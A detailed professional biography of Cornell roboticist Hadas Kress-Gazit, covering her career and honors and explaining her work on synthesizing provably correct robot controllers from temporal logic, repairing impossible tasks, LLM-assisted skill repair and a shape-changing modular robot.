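# Hadas Kress-Gazit: a professional biography

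## Education, appointments and honors

Hadas Kress-Gazit is a roboticist and the Geoffrey S.M. Hedrick Sr. Professor in Cornell University's Sibley School of Mechanical and Aerospace Engineering, where she leads the Verifiable Robotics Research Group. She applies formal methods to robots. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and proving whether it does it.

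Her work bears on AI safety because she studies what can be guaranteed about a robot before it acts. Engineers more often rely on running the robot, counting its failures and fixing them. On its website, her group, Verifiable Robotics, asks how to automatically create controllers, the programs that decide what a robot does next from what it senses, from high-level goals, and how to guarantee that the resulting machines will behave correctly. For much of her career, those controllers were generated from tasks that people had written in logic. Many newer robots learn their behavior from data instead, and often nobody has written the task in a form that a proof could use. In *Formal methods for robotics in the age of big data*, a 2025 talk at Princeton, Kress-Gazit discussed what role formal methods can, and should, play now that robots learn this way.

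### Specification, verification and synthesis

In the abstract of that talk, she defines formal methods as "mathematical techniques for describing systems, capturing requirements, and providing guarantees". For example, a household robot might have to carry dirty cups to the kitchen. To describe the system, an engineer writes a model that includes the rooms and the doors between them, what the robot can do (drive, pick up, put down), and what its sensors can detect (a cup, a person, a shut door).

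The requirements go into a specification, a precise statement, usually a logical formula, of what the robot must and must not do. In English, the cup robot's specification might be "whenever you see a dirty cup, eventually put it in the sink, and never drive while a person is standing in front of you." To write this as a formula, the engineer has to settle details that the English leaves vague. In the logics that Kress-Gazit uses most, "eventually" means at some point, with no deadline, so a robot that takes a week to put one cup in the sink still meets the requirement.

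The engineer also has to write down how the surroundings may behave. If someone can shut the kitchen door forever, no program can guarantee that a robot that cannot open doors will reach the sink. So the engineer adds an environment assumption, for instance that a shut door always opens again eventually, and the guarantee holds only while that assumption is true.

In verification, a computer checks an existing controller against the specification over every sequence of events that the model permits. It either confirms that the controller always meets the specification or produces a sequence in which it doesn't. For example, it might find that after picking up a cup, the robot keeps driving when a child steps in front of it, because the programmer forgot to check for people in the carrying routine. A hundred test runs would miss that mistake if no child happened to walk past.

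Kress-Gazit specializes in synthesis, in which an algorithm takes a model, a specification and a set of assumptions, and either builds a controller that meets the specification by construction or reports that no such controller exists. She describes her specialty as "automatically creating verifiable robot controllers for complex high-level tasks". The Kavraki Lab, a robotics laboratory at Rice University, states the usual condition for its similar project, Robosynth, which is that every run of the synthesized program meets the user's requirements as long as the environment behaves according to the assumed model.

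A person still has to decide what to ask for. If the specification doesn't require the cup to stay upright, a controller proven to meet that specification may still spill the coffee.

### From Penn to Cornell

Kress-Gazit received her PhD in Electrical and Systems Engineering from the University of Pennsylvania in 2008. Her adviser was George Pappas, according to Academic Tree's *George J. Pappas*, an entry in a user-edited genealogy of researchers. Pappas is a control theorist and a former director of Penn's General Robotics, Automation, Sensing and Perception (GRASP) laboratory, according to IEEE CSS's *George J. Pappas*. The genealogy is weak evidence by itself, but their joint publications are consistent with it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Pappas, George J* repository page lists an April 2005 paper on robot motion planning that she wrote with Pappas and Georgios Fainekos, another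 of his students. The three later published *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009), on generating controllers from logical specifications.

In March 2008 she presented the work at MIT in a talk titled *Translating reactive tasks to reactive controllers*. Her example of an order a robot should accept was "Search for Nemo and if you find him transmit his location". The task is reactive, meaning that the right action depends on what the robot senses along the way. She proposed that anyone could state a mission in structured English (a restricted set of sentence patterns) and software would turn it into a controller, instead of engineers coding, testing and verifying each behavior by hand. She also planned to show how the method could handle tasks from the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. She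 said in the abstract that the guarantee holds "under some assumptions".

She worked as a research scientist at the GRASP laboratory, according to her biography on the website The Conversation, and then joined Cornell's faculty in 2009. She works in a school of mechanical engineering there, although her degree is in electrical engineering and many of her tools come from computer science. According to the biography on her group's site, Verifiable Robotics, the group synthesizes ideas from robotics, formal methods, control, computational linguistics and hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

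Cornell promoted Kress-Gazit to full professor in October 2020. According to the notice on her group's Verifiable Robotics news page, she has developed theory, algorithms and software that let robots perform high-level tasks "with established performance guarantees". She later received the Hedrick chair, which she held by March 2025.

### Awards

The National Science Foundation gave Kress-Gazit a CAREER award in 2010, soon after she arrived at Cornell. These awards support junior faculty who excel at research and teaching and combine the two (Polhemus, 2017, *Stefanie Tellex Wins A CAREER Award For Robots That Help People*). Hers ran until 2015 under the title *Formal Methods for Robotics and Automation*, which is still a fair description of her work.

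In 2012 she won a DARPA Young Faculty Award, which gives early-career academics money, mentoring and contacts. DARPA's *Young Faculty Award* page describes the long-term aim as developing a generation of researchers who will spend a significant part of their careers on national security. That year DARPA chose 51 of 560 applicants for grants of roughly $150,000 a year over two years, according to an agency release in RF Cafe's *DARPA Opens International Dialog on Satellite Servicing*. Her group lists four more projects with DARPA money between 2014 and 2020.

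DARPA's (2026) list of recipients gives her project's title as *Autonomous robots: Explaining failures and boosting success of high-level tasks* and her mentor as Gill Pratt, a DARPA program manager. Pratt mentored two other members of the 2012 class, one working on movement over loose ground and the other on soft materials for robots. Of the three projects, only hers was about how a robot decides what to do.

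The phrase "explaining failures" refers to a practical problem with synthesis. When the algorithm reports that no controller exists, a user who entered a reasonable task learns only that something is wrong with it. For the cup robot, the cause might be the kitchen door, but someone has to work that out. Kress-Gazit has continued to work on this problem. *Hadas Kress-Gazit*, a speaker page for a summer school at the Swedish university KTH, includes the abstract of a later talk in which she asks what happens if the robot fails and promises feedback methods that help people anticipate and reason about failures.

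Cornell's College of Engineering honored her teaching in 2013 and 2019. Expertise Finder's *Hadas Kress-Gazit, Cornell University* lists the 2013 award as the Fiona Ip Li '78 and Donald Li '75 Excellence in Teaching Award. Her group's project list includes a 2010 grant from the software company MathWorks for a simulator and sensors for the iRobot Create, a small programmable robot, to improve courses from freshman to graduate level.

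The college also gave her its research award. Her group announced it in November 2020, but her own biography dates it to 2021. Both dates probably refer to the same award, announced in one year and dated to the next.

Her highest professional honor is her election as a Fellow of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional society in her field. She was elected in December 2020 as part of the class of 2021. The society's rules limit each year's new Fellows to 0.1% of its voting members, and that year's class had 282 people (IEEE, 2021). Its Robotics and Automation Society (IEEE RAS) evaluated ten of them. Her citation reads "For contributions to automated control synthesis and formal methods for robotics", and it is the only one of the ten to mention formal methods. Several of the others are for work on a particular type of robot, such as underwater,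 surgical or swimming robots.

### Conference leadership and advocacy

Roboticists publish much of their work at conferences, so conference organizers have considerable influence over what the field reads. Kress-Gazit was program chair of Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) in 2018 and of the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), the flagship conference of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, in 2022. She was also president of the RSS board from 2019 to 2023. She has served on DARPA's Information Science and Technology (ISAT) study group, which advises the agency on directions for computing research.

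She and four colleagues wrote an article for the society's magazine about who gets such jobs. *Gender Diversity of Conference Leadership* (Graesser, Faust and colleagues, 2021) covers three roles: general chair, program chair and plenary speaker. Its supplement lists 11 conferences, including ICRA but not RSS, and its breakdown by country runs from 2002 to 2018, before her own term at ICRA. According to the event notice, IEEE RAS's *Gender Diversity of Conference Leadership* (2021), she and her colleagues studied these roles because the people who hold them pick organizing committees, choose speakers and make the final decisions on papers.

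Graesser and colleagues found that women held about 20% of the roles, despite recent improvement, and that the same small pool of women tended to fill them. Leadership teams were also more diverse when the general chair was a woman. This correlation may arise because women in the top job appoint more women, or because a community that is already changing both selects women as chairs and forms more diverse teams. The first explanation has some support, since these leaders help choose the organizing committee, but the figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

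The numbers are also small, with three women or fewer holding a given role in many years. Graesser and colleagues found no significant average difference in how long ago men and women in these posts had earned their degrees, but they warn that the small numbers make firm conclusions difficult. One unusual year can strongly affect data like these, and the University of New Mexico's *Diversity & Outreach* page describes the 2015 robotics and automation conference, which falls within the period, as entirely led by women. The data also record perceived gender, inferred from imperfect signals, so some people will be misclassified, including all nonbinary people. These errors seem unlikely to overturn the main finding, since misclassification would have to be very common for the true share to be near half rather than 20%.

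The article came from the society's Women in Engineering committee, which also sent recommendations to the society's administrative committee. Kress-Gazit helped lead a public discussion of the results on June 4, 2021. Her biographies at KTH and on her group's site mention awards, without naming them, for advocacy on behalf of groups traditionally underrepresented in science and engineering.

At Cornell this interest became part of her job. Her biography for the March 2025 talk at Princeton also lists her as Associate Dean for Diversity and Academic Affairs of the College of Engineering. It is unclear whether she still holds that post in late 2026. The KTH biography and the one on her group's site list only the professorship, but both are undated and short, and both also omit her NSF and DARPA awards and every conference post. The missing deanship is therefore poor evidence that she has given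 it up.

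## Research at Penn: generating robot controllers from temporal logic

Kress-Gazit's doctoral work dealt with a gap between two kinds of robot software. A motion planner computes how to steer a robot from one place to another, given its shape and how it moves. A task planner computes the robot's steps and their order, treating each step as a single move, such as "go to the kitchen". Engineers usually put the task planner on top and the motion planner underneath, but nothing guaranteed that the two together would complete the task. A correct task plan could still fail if the robot, driving from the hall to the kitchen, cut across a room that the plan put off limits. In 2009 Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote that, because of this layering, methods that dealt with the whole system had been lacking until very recently.

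### From fixed plans to robots that react

Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, started with a robot that doesn't need to sense its surroundings. They divided its map into cells, searched for a sequence of cells that satisfied a logical formula, and converted that sequence into continuous motion. For the search they used a model checker, a program built for verification. The usual way to get a plan from a model checker is to have it test the claim that no sequence of cells satisfies the formula. If such a sequence exists, the checker returns it as a counterexample. Fainekos and colleagues guarantee that if the sequence satisfies the formula, the robot's actual path does too.

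This is enough for orders like "visit these rooms in this sequence and keep out of the corridor", but not for reactive tasks such as "look for someone and stop when you find them", because a fixed plan has to be right before the robot sets off. In the 2007 conference paper *Where's Waldo?*, the three handled such tasks by generating a strategy with a response for every sensor reading that might come up. (Kress-Gazit was a finalist for the conference's best student paper award.) In 2007 the robot checked its sensors only when it entered a new cell. By 2009 it could also react while crossing a cell, and tasks could include actions other than driving, such as switching on a camera.

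Her 2008 papers covered the two themes of her MIT talk that March, structured English and the DARPA Urban Challenge. Driving in traffic suits the method fairly well because much of it consists of rules about how to respond to what the car senses. Structured English addressed a more basic obstacle, that few people can write temporal logic formulas. Kress-Gazit and colleagues concede in the 2009 paper that writing them "requires some experience and is not always intuitive".

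### Writing the task as a formula

The 2009 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* gives the full method. The engineer first divides a map into convex polygons, or cells, in which a straight line between any two points stays inside the cell. Each cell gets a proposition, a statement that is true or false at any moment. The proposition r1 is true while the robot is in cell 1, and exactly one cell proposition is true at a time. Each action and each sensor also gets a proposition, and an action's proposition is true while the robot is performing it. Sensors therefore have to be binary. A thermometer indicates only whether the temperature is above or below a threshold, and a camera indicates only whether the target is in view.

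Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines these propositions into statements about an infinite sequence of steps. It has four operators that matter here:

- ○p, "next": p is true at the next step.
- p U q, "until": q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then.
- ◇p, "eventually": p is true now or at some later step.
- □p, "always": p is true at every step from now on.

The operators can be nested. In a sequence that satisfies □◇p, every step is followed by a later one where p is true, so p is true infinitely often. For example, "keep visiting room 1" is written as □◇r1.

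Synthesis from unrestricted LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which is too slow for most robots. Kress-Gazit and colleagues instead used a restricted class, generalized reactivity(1) or GR(1), for which Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar had published a much faster algorithm in 2006. The specification has the form "environment assumption ⇒ robot behavior". Each side has initial conditions that fix what may be true at the start, transition rules that limit what may change from one step to the next, and goals that must come true infinitely often.

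The restriction rules out some reasonable orders, such as "At some point, settle in room 1 and never leave" (◇□r1), because the formula doesn't specify when the robot must settle. It does allow "As soon as the bell rings, stay in room 1 forever." The authors report that they could write or translate most of the specifications they had come across.

### A two-room example

In a made-up example, a robot has to keep visiting two adjacent rooms but must stand still whenever it sees a person. The example uses two cell propositions, r1 and r2, and one sensor proposition, *person*.

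| Part of the formula | Environment assumption | Robot behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | No person in view | The robot is in room 1 |
| Transition rules | None: people may come and go at any step | Be in exactly one room; if a person is in view at the next step, stay in the same room |
| Goals | None, for now | □◇r1 and □◇r2 |

No controller can satisfy this specification. A person might walk in at the first step and never leave, and the robot would then have to stay in room 1 and never reach room 2. This may be unlikely, but the specification allows it, so the synthesis algorithm reports that the task is impossible.

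Suppose the environment's side also has one goal, □◇¬*person*, which means that the view is clear infinitely often. A very simple controller then works. The robot crosses to the other room when the view is clear and otherwise stays put. It therefore crosses infinitely often and keeps visiting both rooms, though, as with the cup robot, there is no deadline.

The engineer could also have weakened the robot's goals, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues do in their main example. A robot on a map of twelve regions must look for Nemo in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If it finds him, it stays there and turns on its camera; if he disappears, it turns the camera off and resumes the search. The goal for region 1 is □◇(r1 ∨ *Nemo*), meaning "infinitely often, be in region 1 or see Nemo", and the goals for the other three regions have the same form. If Nemo stays in view forever, the robot meets all four goals by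 standing still with its camera on, so the engineer doesn't have to assume that he will leave.

The Nemo specification's one assumption about the sensor is that its reading can't change while the robot is outside those four regions. Twelve regions, a camera and a sensor give 48 combinations of values, but the rules relating them allow only 16.

### Synthesis as a game

The algorithm treats the specification as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the environment sets the sensor values within its transition rules. The robot sees those values and then moves within its own rules. If the robot has a strategy that satisfies its goals whatever the environment does, the algorithm extracts it as an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them based on the sensor readings. The automaton in the two-room example has four states, one for each combination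 of room and whether a person is in view.

When the environment can win, the engineer gets no controller, which can expose a mistake in the task. In another example from the 2009 paper, a robot herds dogs, cats and mice around 35 regions under ten rules. One rule originally required it to start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse. Another required the same for dogs unless it was already herding a cat, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat together. A robot that saw a dog and a cat at once could not obey all three, so the method produced no automaton, and the authors rewrote the rule about cats.

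At worst, the computation time grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states can multiply the time by eight. The main difficulty is how quickly the number of states grows. Two rooms and one sensor give 2 × 2 = 4 states, while twelve regions and ten sensors give 12 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288. Each additional sensor or on-off action doubles the count unless the rules exclude some combinations. In 2009 Kress-Gazit and colleagues could generate an automaton with a few hundred states in seconds, and one with 50,000 states in about an hour on an ordinary desktop computer.

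They suggested controlling several robots by giving each its own formula and treating the others as part of its environment. In their example, one robot finds Nemo and transmits the region number, which the second robot receives as a sensor reading. This keeps each synthesis problem small but doesn't cover tasks that require joint timing, such as two robots entering a room at exactly the same moment.

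### From the automaton to the floor

The automaton selects the robot's next move, such as from region 3 to region 5, and a continuous controller carries it out. The method uses a library of these controllers, each of which drives the robot from any point in one cell into a chosen neighboring cell without entering a third. The authors took theirs from earlier work by David Conner and two colleagues, who compute a smooth field of directions across each polygon for the robot to follow.

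The running program is a short loop that reads the sensors, picks the automaton's next state, and applies the controller that drives the robot toward that state's region. When the robot enters that region, the program moves to the new state and switches actions on or off as that state requires. If the robot is in any region other than the current or next one, the program stops with an error.

Each continuous controller always drives the robot into the intended cell without entering a third cell, so the robot passes through the same regions, in the same order, as the path in the automaton. Anything proved about that sequence of regions therefore also holds for the robot's motion. If a controller sometimes lets the robot cut across the corner of a third cell, the argument fails even if the logic is sound.

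### What the proof assumes

The theorem guarantees that the robot's path and actions satisfy the specification if the sensors are always accurate, the map is complete, the cells and controllers faithfully represent the robot's motion, and the surroundings satisfy the written assumption. The last condition fails if, for example, the Nemo robot sees Nemo in region 9, where he isn't supposed to be detectable. Its automaton then has no next state. The same can happen if someone picks up the robot and carries it to another region. Kress-Gazit and colleagues expect the program to halt in most such cases, which is tolerable for a small robot in a corridor but worse for a car in traffic.

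Kress-Gazit and her co-authors acknowledged these conditions and had answers to some of them. They pointed out that the assumption about the surroundings can be very general, as in the Nemo example, where the specification holds whether or not he is there. To handle more states, they proposed storing the states symbolically and splitting tasks into levels. They left imperfect sensors and partly unknown maps to future research.

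They answered the objection about motion most fully. The 2009 method models a robot whose velocity the program can set directly, as if it had no mass. A real robot moving at speed can't stop or turn instantly. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, a December 2008 preprint by Fainekos, Girard, Kress-Gazit and Pappas, describes a method that controls acceleration instead. They plan a path for the massless robot, prove that a robot with mass can follow it within a fixed distance, and tighten the specification by that distance, so that the robot still satisfies the original task even when it strays as far as it can.

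In their construction the distance is twice the planned top speed, provided the motors can accelerate enough. With lengths in meters and times in seconds, a plan limited to 0.2 meters per second needs a margin of 0.4 meters on each side, which closes any corridor narrower than 0.8 meters, and a higher top speed closes more of the map. The task in the preprint by Fainekos and colleagues is also a fixed sequence of areas, without sensors. For reactive tasks, the 2009 paper relies on substituting other cell controllers, such as ones for vehicles that steer like cars.

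### Which limits remain

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) still presents GR(1) as a useful compromise that is less expressive than full LTL but requires less computation. Many of the open problems it lists concern assumptions made in the 2009 work.

Perfect sensing is the clearest case. Tumova and colleagues explain that if sensor noise is random, the guarantee must be probabilistic. Planners can then use a probability distribution over the robot's possible locations. In one of the group's examples, the robot detours through well-lit areas, where it can locate itself better, before it goes near an obstacle. This approach is a real advance over assuming there is no noise, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

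Disturbances such as wind and currents pose a similar difficulty, because the engineer has to specify how strong they can get. No plan exists if the estimate is too high, and the guarantee fails if the actual disturbance exceeds it. In earlier work on an underwater vehicle, two of the three authors computed the strongest disturbance under which the task is still achievable. The guarantee still depends on an assumption about the environment, but an operator can check it before launch by comparing that limit with the sea that day.

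Tumova and colleagues say a central open challenge is to synthesize controllers for changing environments without losing the guarantee of correctness. They also note that for many real settings, a model of the robot and its environment is only approximate or doesn't exist.

Synthesis can now handle much larger problems, and the 2009 decision to use symbolic representation was a good one. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesized supervisors, programs that choose which of a robot's abilities to run next. (The 2009 method used cell controllers from the same Conner.) One of their tasks, in which a simulated robot fetches butter and bread from a kitchen, had 51 true-or-false variables, giving over two quadrillion combinations before the rules exclude any. Their software needed about seven and a half minutes on average. Running time varies widely, however.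 Shuffling the order in which the file declared the variables, without changing the task, gave a standard deviation of more than four minutes. For one drone specification, the software reached no verdict in 24 hours on an older computer and took 16.6 hours on a faster one.

The same paper also documents that a controller can satisfy a formula of the form "assumption ⇒ behavior" by making the assumption false, since the formula is then true whatever the robot does. Better sensors and faster computers won't fix this problem. Suppose the engineer of the two-room robot had instead written the assumption as "infinitely often, the robot is in room 2 and sees no person." A robot can make this false by parking in room 1 forever. The formula then requires no particular behavior, and the algorithm may accept parking as a winning strategy. The 2009 paper mentions in passing that a robot can win by blocking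 the environment's goals.

Conner and colleagues show how easily this happens with a specification that looks sensible. They wanted the kitchen robot to retry failed actions, so they assumed, roughly, that an action the robot has started but not completed will eventually succeed. But an action can only succeed if the robot attempts it. The synthesis software correctly reported that the specification was achievable, but in one strategy that they traced, the supervisor could get into a cycle of trying to put things down and never again try to drive. The unfinished drive could then never succeed, so the assumption failed and the specification no longer required the robot to deliver the food.

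Their auditing program found traps of this kind in all 44 trials of that formulation on the kitchen task. Computation time and memory use did not clearly indicate the traps. The same formulation produced usable controllers for a coffee machine and a river-crossing puzzle, so the problem doesn't affect every specification of this type. Still, somebody has to inspect the synthesized strategy as well as the verdict, at least when the robot's own choices can affect the assumption.

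Conner and colleagues instead recommend a weaker requirement, that infinitely often the robot either reaches the goal or has an action fail. The robot must then reach the goal if failures eventually stop, but if they never stop, it can keep failing forever without violating its specification. This guarantee covers only the abstract strategy and depends on each ability correctly reporting its own success or failure. The team tested that reporting in simulation and in drone flights but did not prove it correct.

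## The Verifiable Robotics Research Group: people and robot experiments

The method Kress-Gazit developed at Penn works if the user's task is achievable and the robot's surroundings behave as assumed. At Cornell, much of her group's research has addressed what to do when either condition fails. The group has also used synthesized controllers on more complicated hardware, including a robot that changes shape and so has many more ways to break than a small robot driving around a corridor.

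US government agencies have funded most of this work. The group's project list includes grants from the NSF, DARPA, the Army Research Office and the Office of Naval Research. From 2012 to 2017 the group also took part in ExCAPE, an NSF program on using synthesis to design software. Industry funding is rarer, but Toyota Material Handling North America supported the project *Warehouse automation in a day* in 2019 and 2020.

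### Explaining why a task is impossible

In 2010 Cameron Finucane, Gangyuan Jing and Kress-Gazit published LTLMoP (Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning), a Python toolkit that implements the Penn method. The user writes instructions in structured English and links each proposition to code that reads a sensor or performs an action. LTLMoP turns the sentences into a formula, synthesizes an automaton and runs it in simulation or on a real robot. Kai Weng Wong, another of its developers, finished his PhD with Kress-Gazit in 2018 and now works on motion planning at the robotics company Aescape.

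Users no longer had to write formulas, but they could still specify impossible tasks. Vasumathi Raman worked with Kress-Gazit for several years on explaining what is wrong with such tasks. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that combines much of that work and both accepts and responds in ordinary English.

A robot's task can be impossible for two reasons. It is contradictory (technically, "unsatisfiable") if the robot fails whatever its surroundings do, as when it is told both "Don't go to the kitchen" and "Visit the kitchen." It is defeatable ("unrealizable") if the robot could succeed in some circumstances, but its surroundings are allowed to behave in a way that stops it. For example, the task of patrolling two rooms is contradictory if no route connects them, and defeatable if someone may permanently shut the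 door between them.

This matters because the two kinds of task need different fixes. The user has to drop or change an instruction to fix a contradictory task, since no assumption about the surroundings will help. That can also fix a defeatable task, but the user can instead add an assumption, as with the cup robot's kitchen door.

The 2013 analysis by Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, could detect that the safety rules contradicted each other, but not which ones. Their later method looks for a minimal core, a set of requirements that is impossible together but becomes possible if the user removes any one of them. For contradictory tasks, the software writes the robot's first few steps as a true-or-false formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. If there are none, the solver returns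 a minimal set of clashing parts, which the software traces back to the user's sentences.

Lignos and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot told to keep its camera off in restricted areas, avoid the lounge, start in the central hall and always keep the camera on. The camera rules clearly conflict, but the software also lists the lounge instruction as part of the conflict. This is correct because the lounge isn't restricted, so without that instruction the robot could enter it as it switched the camera on. The restricted-area rule covers many rooms, and the software picks out only the three hallways that matter.

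Defeatable tasks are harder to explain because the solver would have to check every way the environment might behave, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The software therefore uses a counterstrategy, a winning strategy for the environment in the synthesis game, and also lets the user play against it. The user chooses the robot's moves while the software controls the environment. When the user tries a forbidden move, the software shows which instruction it would break.

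Fourteen people tried the language part of the system in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, and all of them completed it. They gave 628 commands. Lignos and colleagues excluded 69 for reasons such as typing errors, jokes and repeats of commands the system had already failed to understand. The system understood 526 of the other 559, or 94%. Counting every excluded command as a failure would lower this to 84%, but that is too harsh because some asked for things the robot couldn't do. The study is decent evidence that untrained people can give the robot orders. It didn't test whether the explanations help people repair a faulty task; the paper only gives worked examples of this.

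### Proposing the missing skill

Even with a good explanation, the user still has to work out the repair. Adam Pacheck, a PhD student in the group, developed software that suggests what abilities the robot would need. Pacheck, George Konidaris of Brown University and Kress-Gazit describe the main experiment in *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2019). Konidaris had earlier co-developed the method the robot uses to learn its own symbols.

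In the Penn work, an engineer chose the propositions. Here, the robot performs each skill many times while cameras record where the objects end up. The software groups similar outcomes and makes each group a symbol, such as "block 3's y-coordinate is about −0.3 meters". It then writes the logical rules itself, specifying which symbols must be true before the robot may use a skill and which ones the skill changes. If a skill has more than one possible outcome, the rules allow any of them, and the environment determines which one occurs.

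Pacheck and colleagues used a Baxter, a two-armed robot, with three blocks on a table marked with seven locations. Each of the robot's ten skills moved a block from one place to another. The team recorded between 60 and 137 executions of each skill, from which the software learned 19 symbols. When a switch was on, the robot had to stack block 2 on block 1 and put block 3 at location F. When the switch was off, it had to stack block 1 on block 2 and put block 3 at location C. Location C was slightly raised, so block 3 sometimes fell into the neighboring location G. Synthesis succeeded only after the team assumed that block 3 would eventually stay at C if the robot kept putting it back. It took 12 seconds and produced an automaton with 58 states.

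Block 3 had to go through location B to get from C to F. Pacheck and colleagues blocked that route in four ways and had the software search for new skills that would make the task possible again.

| Change | New skills tested | Working suggestions | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 must never be at B | 62 | 6 | 9.9 minutes |
| The robot must never use its C-to-B skill | 62 | 3 | 23.1 minutes |
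| The robot has no C-to-B skill, but keeps the symbols learned with it | 1,172 | 68 | 325 minutes |
| The robot has neither the skill nor any data from it | 788 | 17 | 111 minutes |

Each suggestion combines an existing starting condition with a new arrangement of existing symbols, and the software tests it by running synthesis again. In the first two rows, the counterstrategy led to dead ends, states in which the robot had no legal move. All of these dead ends came from attempts to move block 3 out of C, so the software only had to consider new skills that start there. The other two tasks had no dead ends, so the software had to try every starting condition, which took more than five hours in one case.

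Some of the suggestions were physically impossible, including one that would have left block 3 floating in the air because the software had combined one coordinate of location F with two of location C. A person therefore had to choose, and the sensible choice was to move block 3 straight from C to F. The team programmed that skill, recorded 57 executions of it and had the software relearn its symbols. All four tasks were then achievable. Pacheck and colleagues show the robot carrying out the original task but don't report how often it succeeded.

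The search also can't suggest a place where the robot has never put anything, because it only recombines symbols the robot already has. In the last row of the table, for example, the robot had no symbol for block 3 being at B, so no suggestion could involve that location.

Pacheck, James and colleagues (2023) extended the work in a journal article with the same title. They added a second repair method, which uses synthesis to find new skills instead of listing candidates and can also modify existing skills. They tried the framework on a Baxter robot moving plates and a Kinova arm moving vials, and in some cases the robot learned its symbols from raw images. In their 2022 preprint, they left for future work the task of extending the synthesis-based method to specifications like those for the plates. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit also published a 2023 paper on repairs that a robot can physically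 carry out.

### Using a language model to guess repairs

Pacheck's software repairs a task before the robot starts. Assumptions can also fail while the robot is working, and then the proof no longer applies. In 2018, Wong, Rüdiger Ehlers and Kress-Gazit published controllers that keep following their safety rules when an assumption is temporarily violated. In 2024, Qian Meng and Kress-Gazit adapted the repair method to handle longer violations by finding new skills while the robot is working, but it was too slow for large problems.

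Meng and Zhou wrote *INPROVF* (2025) with Kress-Gazit and Kilian Weinberger, who is also at Cornell. Their method uses a large language model to suggest new robot skills and formal methods to check them. In one example, a factory robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. It must never take an empty cup into a certain region, and its controller assumes that the cup can become full or empty only while it is on a table. Then the cup becomes empty in the robot's gripper, halfway between the tables. The robot needs a new skill for going back, so that it can put the cup down and wait for someone to refill it.

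The language model, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, first describes the map and the existing controller in ordinary English. It then proposes new skills, giving the conditions before, during and after each one. A parser checks the format. The software relaxes the broken assumption to allow what just happened and checks whether the task is achievable with the new skills. If it isn't, the software analyzes the counterstrategy and sends the model a short description of the problem, for instance that a new skill would drive the robot into a region with a traffic cone. This repeats for up to five rounds.

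A bad guess therefore wastes time but doesn't introduce logical errors into the controller. A skill that passes the check still only describes conditions, and someone or something has to turn it into a motion the robot can perform.

Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations in four computer models of workspaces, three times each. The system repaired the violation in 35 of the 36 runs. It repaired 26 without feedback from the formal analysis and 20 without the English descriptions, so both parts seem to matter a good deal. The older method, which uses no language model, never finished within the 50-minute limit in the three larger workspaces. When the team removed the limit for one violation, the program ran for more than five hours before the computer ran out of memory.

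In the smallest workspace, the new system took 92 seconds on average and the older one took 144. Meng and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair because the language model runs on heavily optimized graphics processors and the older program doesn't.

The 92 seconds also exclude the time the model takes to write the English descriptions, which it does once for each workspace beforehand. In the smallest workspace this took about 82 seconds, so the older method was quicker overall for a single violation. The newer method's advantage is in the large problems, which the older method couldn't solve at all.

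A stronger language model would probably produce better guesses, but each would still have to pass the formal check, and Meng and colleagues list speeding up that check as future work. They also acknowledge that 12 violations is a small set, since the field has no standard benchmark for this kind of repair. They thank Bo-Ruei Huang and Andrew Violette for help with an example. Each has a 2026 paper with Kress-Gazit, according to the publication database RankDBLP.

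### A robot that changes shape

The group's best-known hardware project began in 2013 with NSF funding. Kress-Gazit led it with Mark Campbell, also at Cornell, and Mark Yim of Penn, who builds modular robots, which are made of identical units that can detach, move and reconnect to form a different body. *High-level perception and control for autonomous reconfigurable modular robots*, the team's project slides, describes a planned final demonstration in which the same modules would inspect a car and make a delivery within an hour.

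The system they published in *Science Robotics* in 2018 delivered and retrieved objects but did not inspect cars. *An Integrated System for Perception-Driven Autonomy with Modular Robots*, a 2017 preprint by Daudelin, Jing and colleagues, describes it. Each module is an 80-millimeter cube with wheels and magnetic faces, and one larger module carries the cameras and a computer. The user writes a task in LTLMoP without mentioning the robot's shape. For a delivery, the instructions are roughly "explore until you see the mailbox, drive to it, then drop the object". A library lists ten behaviors for four body shapes and the type of surroundings each one suits. If the robot can't carry out the controller's command in its current shape, it rebuilds itself.

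It performed three tasks in spaces it had not mapped beforehand:

- It collected a green can from open floor and a pink spool of wire from a narrow gap between two trash cans. It drove as a "Car" and changed into a long-armed "Proboscis" to pull the spool out.
- It delivered a circuit board to a mailbox at the top of some stairs, which it climbed as a "Snake".
- It stuck a postage stamp on a box about 25 centimeters above the floor, again as the Proboscis.

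The mailbox and stamp tasks had the same high-level specification, but the robot chose different bodies because its cameras detected stairs in one case and a high target in the other. Moving one module to a new position took about a minute, compared with 5 to 15 minutes in earlier systems.

Daudelin and colleagues also sort 24 failures by cause. Hardware caused 10, perception 6, human error 4, navigation 3 and the network 1. They attribute all 24 to attempts at one task but identify it inconsistently, using the mailbox demonstration's number but describing the stamp demonstration. Electronic Design's *Shape-Shifting Modular Robot is More than the Sum of Its Parts* reports that the mailbox task took 24 attempts before it succeeded, and that the stairs were a particular problem. Laursen (2018), in *This Robot Transforms Itself to Navigate an Obstacle Course*, reports that the robot completed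 each task in multiple trials. None of these accounts gives the number of successes, so the success rate is unknown. If the Electronic Design report is right, the rate was very low on the stairs, at least at first.

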